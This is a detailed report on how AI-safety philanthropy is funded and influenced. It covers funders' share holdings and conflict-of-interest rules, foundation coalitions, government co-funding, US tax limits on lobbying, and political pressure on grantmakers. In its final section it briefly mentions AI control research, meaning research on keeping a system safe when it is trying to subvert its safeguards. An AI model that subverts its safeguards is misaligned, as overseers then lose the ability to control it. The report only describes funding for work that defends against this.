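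Altman's fortune comes mostly from hundreds of start-up investments, not from OpenAI shares, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). He contributed $14 million of the $60 million cost of his most visible philanthropic project, which gave cash to people on low incomes.

Anthropic also gives directly. It has committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation for programmes that use its AI system Claude in health and farming, and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside non-profits. At $150,000 each, the fellows could be very useful to small organisations, but they also tie each organisation that accepts one to Anthropic. A charity with a fellow may learn to do its work with Claude and be reluctant to offend the company that paid for the help, even if Anthropic never asks for anything.

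The Next Web objected that founder shares, employee shares and company budgets all come from "the same handful of companies". AI-safety funding from these sources will be most plentiful when AI companies are doing well, which is probably also when they are releasing powerful systems quickly and the field needs it most. But if a serious accident led to strict regulation and a crash in AI shares, donors would have less to give just as governments wanted more safety research.

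The expected money is already changing grants in global health. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures were speeding up their spending in that field, partly because they expect much more from Good Ventures and other funders in the coming years. Coefficient wants to create large projects that future donors can support, so it is coordinating with people who may not yet have decided to give. Funders of AI safety could do the same by paying now to train researchers whom Anthropic's new donors might employ later, but they would bear the cost alone if those donors chose to fund something else.

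### Rules that protect independence

In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it will donate any shares it receives from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies bed nets. Coefficient invests in companies because some safety work happens there. Theorem, for example, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, began as a research non-profit with Coefficient's support and later became a start-up.

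Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)'s *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient will hand over the shares immediately so that its work on AI policy remains "credibly independent". Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of these investments by the end of 2027, according to Manifund. Nobody knows what the shares will be worth, and AMF doesn't expect cash from them for some time.

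This is a strong rule because Coefficient no longer profits directly if a law it supports helps a company it partly owns. But it could still benefit indirectly, because it is one of AMF's largest donors. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million of a $276 million grant to AMF, its largest grant ever. If the shares eventually bring AMF $300 million, and Coefficient then gives AMF $100 million less than it otherwise would have, a third of the gain effectively returns to Coefficient's budget.

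That is less likely because AMF believes it could use $4–5 billion of new money over six years, so it could use both the shares and Coefficient's grants. Coefficient has also just promised another $2 billion for malaria through GiveWell, which suggests it isn't looking for ways to spend less on the disease. The new rule would therefore remove most of the financial conflict in practice, but it seems to apply only to new investments, which would leave out Moskovitz's old Anthropic stake.

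Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each grantmaker to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might affect their work, and to update it at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can then ask for an independent reviewer or remove the grantmaker from the grant investigation. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

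If that policy had existed in 2017, Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI would have needed an exception, and the lawyers might have asked someone outside his household to assess the grant. Coefficient's current procedure probably handles conflicts better, but outsiders have less to check, because the policy covers disclosure to colleagues, whereas the 2017 explanation made public who lived with whom.

Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. This could matter more as it looks into funding the oversight of AI companies, because a company under scrutiny could easily dismiss criticism from a group funded by a rival's staff. Astralis will forgo more money under this rule now that Anthropic has listed its shares, since many of the new donors will be people it has to turn down.

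| Rule | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient donates its AI and biosecurity shares to AMF | Direct profit from companies it backs | Friendly access to their managers, and a wish to see its own choices succeed |
| Moskovitz and Tuna put their Anthropic stake in a non-profit vehicle | Personal profit | A charitable budget that grows with Anthropic |
| Coefficient's staff disclose close ties and may have to step aside | Decisions by someone with an undeclared close tie, if staff follow the rule | Looser friendships, shared beliefs and the hope of a job at an AI company |
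| Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees | The fear of losing those donations | Friendships, shared beliefs and whatever AI shares its other donors own |

Career prospects are probably the hardest of these to regulate. A grantmaker can declare a former employer but may not know who the next one will be. Coefficient could ask staff to declare when they start job talks with an AI company, which its policy is already broad enough to cover. Someone who only hopes to work at Anthropic one day has nothing to declare but may still prefer not to annoy people there. Researchers who depend on grants are in the same position.

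### Do they form one network?

Some critics think the main problem is that funders, researchers and company staff share a way of thinking, which rules about shares and donations don't address. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that produces knowledge together and agrees on what counts as good evidence. The paper analyses four kinds of activity that it says reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It also says that members carry the community's ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

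Coefficient Giving counts it as a success that alumni of MATS, a training programme it supports, work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and that people who took BlueDot's courses now work at major AI companies. A student might, without instructions from anyone, learn about AI risk on a course that Coefficient paid for, do research on a Coefficient grant, take a job at Anthropic and later donate Anthropic shares on Coefficient's advice.

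Studying forums and prizes is a good way to learn how ideas spread, but it can't establish why a funder approved a particular grant. Members of the community may support the same project because they copied one another, or because each assessed it carefully and thought it was good. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare how funders inside and outside the community judged the same applications, preferably before they saw each other's views.

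Part of the funders' reply is that the connections are useful. According to Coefficient's conflict policy, close ties can give its staff helpful context about the organisations they assess. A grantmaker with no contacts at an AI company might well fund research that the company finished two years ago. Tuna argues that managing the risks of AI requires coordination between companies and countries, which would be difficult for a philanthropy that refused to deal with companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that effective altruism's name "definitely has a lot of baggage", but he defended its aim.

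Coefficient has also conceded part of the criticism by asking for other funders who could correct its blind spots. New donors will be less able to do this if they come mainly from Anthropic, take the same courses and hire the same advisers.

The case for a single network is weaker when it comes to the companies' interests. Funders trying to protect AI companies would be unlikely to pay for off-switches or inspections by rivals, as Tallinn offers to do, or to support the AI Whistleblower Initiative, as the GTR AI Safety Fund's parent foundation has done. These funders disagree with the companies, and sometimes with each other, about how AI development should proceed, but almost all of them believe that advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe. Someone who doubts that would find few sympathetic grantmakers at any of them, even if each funder had carefully disposed of its shares.

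## How governments and politics influence what funders support

Officials invite foundations to back government plans and sometimes co-fund research with them. Tax law restricts the policy work a foundation can support, and politicians can attack or investigate funders they dislike. These pressures are easy to document from announcements and laws, but it is much harder to find a grant that a funder made or refused because of them.

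### The $200 million pledge of 2023

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, was in Britain for a global summit on AI safety. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), ten leading foundations had "collectively committed more than $200 million" towards her priorities and were forming a network to coordinate new grants. Harris wanted AI to protect democracy, serve the public interest and benefit workers. She also wanted more transparency and accountability, and stronger international rules.

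The ten funders were the Packard, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. They overlap very little with the funders who pay for most AI safety work, and Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences were not among the ten. Packard was the main link between the two groups, because the AI Safety Fund's founding companies had named it as a partner a week earlier.

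The foundations gave conflicting accounts of whether the $200 million was new money. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) described a coalition that would invest $200 million. But MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* said the ten were "already investing" more than that, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* also counted the $200 million as money already in the field. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) reported that the foundations had not yet said how much more they would give. The foundations had therefore probably already spent or promised most of the $200 million.

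The foundations did announce some grants afterwards. In December 2023 Omidyar Network put up $30 million, which Axios' *Scoop* (2023) called the first of the money "out the door". A spokesperson said Omidyar was worried about concentration in the AI market and about Congress still being in "learning mode", so the funding was partly a response to government inaction.

The San Francisco Foundation, Kapor and Omidyar made similar commitments in response to an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, according to the foundation's *National Funders Commit $25 Million to Center Equity in AI* (2024). Kapor and Omidyar also belonged to Harris's group, so some of the $25 million may count towards both pledges.

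Nobody seems to have published a total for what the ten foundations spent after Harris's announcement. They promised to meet in the new year to take stock, according to the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, but tracking their spending would require a dated list of grants.

Harris chose the five priorities, and the foundations agreed to align their grants with them. But the priorities were broad enough to fit much of what the foundations already did, and the examples in their joint statement were of "ongoing work". Ford's president, Darren Walker, said that Harris was building on years of work by organisations his foundation had supported. If he was right, the foundations and their grantees had influenced the vice-president's priorities before she asked anyone to adopt them. To show that she changed the foundations' priorities,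 someone would need to find a subject that a foundation later took up or dropped because of hers, and the pledge alone is not good evidence of such a change.

It also tied the foundations to one administration. The Kapor Foundation said the effort would work alongside President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. Conservatives had objected from the start. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, described the ten as "largely liberal" and accused them of promoting the administration's AI agenda. The White House had made the charge of partisanship easy to make by advertising that the foundations would advance the vice-president's priorities.

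### Humanity AI

In October 2025, six of the ten foundations (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) and four others (Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and the Siegel Family Endowment) formed a new coalition, Humanity AI. They promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That announcement doesn't mention the 2023 pledge of $200 million, so it would be a mistake to treat the $500 million as a second instalment of it.

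This time the funders chose the priorities themselves: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Democracy and workers had also been on Harris's list, but education and culture were new, and international rules were no longer a separate priority. The change of government may explain some of these differences, but so may the change of members, since Lumina specialises in higher education and Mellon in the arts and humanities.

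The members coordinate more closely than the 2023 announcement required. They make some grants individually, with advice from the group, and others from a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. In Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said that each foundation had "a slightly different angle" and that they would share knowledge. The foundations wanted ordinary people's interests to be better represented in a policy debate that they thought technology companies and investors dominated. Most of the foundations that had supported the government's agenda in 2023 were now trying to influence its agenda instead.

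Humanity AI's funders have announced grants for only a small part of the money. In May 2026 the pooled fund awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Nine organisations received $500,000 each, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Council on Foreign Relations. A further $3 million went to a programme that will hold public discussions about AI in libraries. The MacArthur Foundation has also made $10 million of its own grants in support of the coalition, according to its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

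These sums total $28 million, less than 6 per cent of the $500 million. The other members may have made their own grants, which would raise the figure. Even so, Humanity AI is better evidence of a real change than the 2023 pledge, because it has a pooled fund with named recipients. It is weak evidence of government influence, since no government took part.

### Research that governments and foundations paid for together

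In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds much of the country's university research, opened a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures on "safe learning-enabled systems". These systems learn from data and have to remain safe even in situations that were rare or absent in training. A self-driving car, for example, should not become dangerous the first time it encounters an overturned lorry.

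NSF issued the call for proposals and ran the peer review, so it formally chose the topic and the recipients. But it excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving their performance on ordinary tasks, which looks like a condition Open Philanthropy would have wanted. Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI insist on separating safety work from such improvements, because making a system more capable can also make it more dangerous. Open Philanthropy may have asked for the condition, or NSF may have got it from researchers with the same worry.

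If the partnership between Open Philanthropy and NSF changed either funder's priorities, it probably changed NSF's. Open Philanthropy had already been funding technical safety research for years, whereas NSF was creating a dedicated programme for it. NSF has stayed involved in the subject through AI Forge, a joint programme with DARPA, and Manifund names no philanthropic partner for that programme. This is consistent with a small gift helping to establish a subject that the government later funded itself, but DARPA had its own reasons to want reliable AI.

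Governments took the lead in a later example. In November 2024 an international network of government AI safety institutes met in San Francisco and announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, which includes fake images, recordings and text made with AI. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, promised $3 million. The network had already picked the subject, but Knight didn't have to change direction to take part because it had long funded research on how information spreads online.

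The US government planned to contribute through USAID, its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year. The United States therefore probably never paid its full share. A foundation that plans its grants around a government's promise risks the next government not keeping it.

The network may have influenced other funders. That winter the AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on synthetic media, the only subject in its open calls that matched none of the Frontier Model Forum's workstreams. The governments' agenda is a plausible explanation. But fake images were in the news throughout that election year, and the fund's managers could have thought of the subject on their own.

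In the NSF and Knight cases, as in Britain's Alignment Project, a foundation added money to a government-run programme. This shows that the foundation accepted the programme's subject, but only its correspondence with the government would show who proposed it.

### What tax law lets each funder pay for

American tax law influences policy grants more directly, because it determines which organisations can pay for lobbying. Lobbying here means asking legislators or the public to support or oppose particular legislation. The table gives the main rules for private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company; public charities, which have broader support; and 501(c)(4) non-profits, which can campaign more freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction.

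| Who pays | Research and advice to agencies | Lobbying on a bill | Election campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | No | No |
| Public charity | Yes | Up to a limit | No |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Yes | Without limit | Some, if this is not its main activity |

A private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a tax of 20 per cent of the amount, and far more if it doesn't correct the mistake. But it can influence AI policy in many ways that don't count as lobbying. It can pay experts to advise an agency on a regulation, or to answer a written request from a congressional committee. It can even pay for a study that concludes a bill is a bad idea, as long as the study sets out the facts fairly and doesn't urge readers to contact their legislators.

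Suppose the Larch Institute, an invented public charity, spends $3 million a year, including $200,000 on lobbying. It has chosen a tax option that sets its lobbying limit in dollars. Its limit is $300,000, which is the sum of 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest. It can spend only a quarter of that limit, $75,000, on urging the public to contact legislators.

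One of Larch's projects concerns a bill on the security of AI models. The project costs $500,000, with $400,000 for research and $100,000 for lobbying. A private foundation can give up to $400,000 to this project, as long as it doesn't earmark any of the money for lobbying. If it gives $450,000, it owes tax on the extra $50,000.

However, the limit applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations could give $250,000 each and together fund the entire project, including the lobbying, without owing tax. This gives foundations a reason to co-fund besides sharing risk or information. It also means that a grants database could show two foundations supporting the same "research" project when part of their money had legally paid for lobbying.

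A foundation can avoid the calculation by giving Larch general support, which the institute can spend as it likes within its own limit. Beasley reported that Ford mostly gives its AI grantees multi-year general support and hoped to persuade other members of Harris's network to do the same. Ford's stated reason was that groups need to adapt. General support also lets them respond when a bill suddenly appears, which a grant for a named research project may not allow.

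If Larch spent $1 million on advertisements urging voters to ring their senators, it would far exceed its lobbying limit. The usual solution is to set up a sister 501(c)(4) organisation with separate accounts. The Center for AI Safety has one, which in 2024 backed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. A private foundation can give to such an organisation only for charitable work other than lobbying, and must monitor how the organisation spends the money. Campaigns therefore depend mainly on wealthy individuals and on other 501(c)(4) organisations, such as the one that Open Philanthropy set up alongside its main grantmaking.

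This division of labour affects what outsiders can see. Private foundations have to list their grants in public tax filings, but 501(c)(4) organisations don't have to name their donors. Someone who adds up the published grants will find most of the research funding but may miss much of the campaign funding. Two donors could also pay for the same advertisements without either learning this from public records.

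The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund is the best sign that these restrictions change who makes a grant. The fund closed partly because of institutional friction over what Manifund calls "policy-adjacent work". It is unclear how much of that friction came from tax law and how much from the caution of the charity that housed the fund. Several of the fund's managers still wanted to support this work and planned to continue making grants through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

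### Donors who suit a group's politics

A grant can be legal and still damage the group that receives it. Coefficient Giving argues that money is "less fungible in policy work" than in delivering services, because a group's donors affect how much influence it has. A malaria charity can buy the same bed nets with anyone's money. A right-of-centre think tank benefits from having recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy from having European ones. (Astralis, with its European base and its refusal of AI company money, suits the second kind of group well.)

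This is the clearest statement by a large AI safety funder that politics affects its grants. Coefficient adds that the set of projects Good Ventures declines has gradually shifted. It doesn't name the conservative groups that "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures" or explain why. Good Ventures may worry that its support would embarrass the groups, or it may object to other things they do. It is also unclear how many of them found another donor.

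Coefficient's solution is to recommend such groups to other donors, but opponents can still attribute those donors' grants to Coefficient. If a conservative donor gives $500,000 to a conservative institute because Coefficient recommended it, the institute can truthfully name a conservative backer, but an opponent who discovers the recommendation will say that Coefficient was behind the grant. The donor's politics are a fair sign of the institute's independence only if the donor really made the decision. Donors have a good answer to that opponent if they sometimes reject Coefficient's recommendations and support groups that it wouldn't.

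The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to build different values into its evaluation process through separate tracks for freedom and fairness. According to Manifund, SFF expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million in 2026. It recommended $31.22 million, almost half of the main round, while the Fairness Track recommended $8.02 million. These totals show which evaluators recommended the money, not the politics of the recipients, so they don't establish that the Freedom Track's larger total was a response to a Republican government. Some freedom causes, such as freedom from government surveillance, have supporters in both parties.

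### Attacks and investigations

Politicians have attacked AI-safety funders and their grantees more often as AI policy has become more contentious. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, wrote to the US attorney general to ask whether GovAI, a research centre based in Britain, should have registered as a foreign agent. The letter does not seem to have deterred Coefficient or SFF, which both supported GovAI afterwards. Coefficient's grant of almost $3 million came only three months later, so its staff may have decided on it before the letter, but SFF made its recommendation well afterwards.

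In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeatedly accused effective altruists and their wealthy backers, including Moskovitz, of spreading fear about AI to justify government control of it. That autumn Coefficient Giving published three articles on its approach to AI, the first explaining why it funds scientific and technological progress as well as safety. The articles answer the charge that it is simply hostile to technology, though it didn't present them as a reply to Sacks. A year later it decided to donate its shares in AI companies, which answered a different charge, that it could profit from the laws it favours.

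Coefficient's total spending shows no sign that it retreated. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled in 2025, but that figure excludes policy grants, which political pressure would be most likely to affect. A better test would compare its policy grants and rejected applications from before and after the attacks, but it doesn't publish the rejections.

Open Society Foundations, a member of Harris's group, has faced a more serious threat. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that a senior Justice Department official had told several federal prosecutors' offices to draw up plans for investigating it. Open Society condemned the accusations as politically motivated attacks on civil society. The dispute concerned its support for left-wing groups in general, not AI. Open Society was not a founding member of Humanity AI in October 2025. Three other foundations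 from the 2023 group were also absent, and no public evidence links Open Society's absence to the threatened investigation.

Companies can also apply pressure through the courts. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, some of which had criticised its plans to restructure. It wanted to know, among other things, whether Musk was funding them. The recipients included the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants. Several of the non-profits called the demands an attempt to intimidate critics, while OpenAI said it was entitled to find out who was backing the groups.

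The Future of Life Institute does not seem to have become more cautious. According to Manifund, it gave $7.08 million in eight grants in 2025. In September 2026 it told the online creators it supports that it was prioritising material about the AI industry's "race-to-replace" people and the risk of losing control of AI. It has paused its fellowships for doctoral students while it reassesses them, but nothing suggests that this is connected to the subpoena.

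SFF offers the best example of public controversy changing a grant. In October 2026 it withdrew a recommendation, citing public statements by the recipient that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". As a more general policy, the company that arranges SFF's grants also does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

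No politician seems to have demanded either step. SFF may have been acting on its values or trying to protect its other grantees from being associated with inflammatory statements. The policy could rule out some valuable campaigns as well as merely offensive ones, since a campaign that angers an AI company's supporters may seem inflammatory to them but necessary to everyone else. Applicants who can't tell what SFF considers inflammatory will probably avoid some campaigns that it would accept.

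### Funders' influence on policymakers

Funders also influence governments, and critics have paid at least as much attention to this. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was the main backer of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows could shift attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes and encourage licensing rules that would suit leading AI companies. Two months later Politico reported that RAND, a large research organisation that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year, had helped with Biden's executive order on AI. Horizon replied that it was independent of its funders and didn't tell fellows what to think. RAND said that its donors didn't determine its recommendations.

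These replies answer the charge that Open Philanthropy gave orders, but a funder can also influence offices by choosing which experts to support. An office with a free specialist in biological risks from AI will probably hear more about those risks than an office with a specialist in discrimination. The office can still ignore the advice, and Congress has long used fellows from scientific societies on similar terms. Fellows are likely to have the most influence on offices with no expertise of their own, which also need them most.

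Coefficient Giving counts its influence on governments as an achievement. It points out that national AI safety institutes have adopted tests it funded, that the British government has cited Epoch AI's research, and that MATS graduates now work in the US government. The funders of Humanity AI disagree with Coefficient Giving about which harms matter most, but they also pay people to inform and persuade officials. Fast Company Middle East reported that they support the AI Now Institute, which gives lawmakers technical advice to make them less reliant on the industry.

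Funders can also shape the government priorities that later influence other funders. Coefficient supported Redwood Research's early work on AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is trying to subvert its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has since taken up this kind of research, and other philanthropies help fund its Alignment Project. A funder that joins such a project may believe it is following the government's priorities when it is partly following another funder's.
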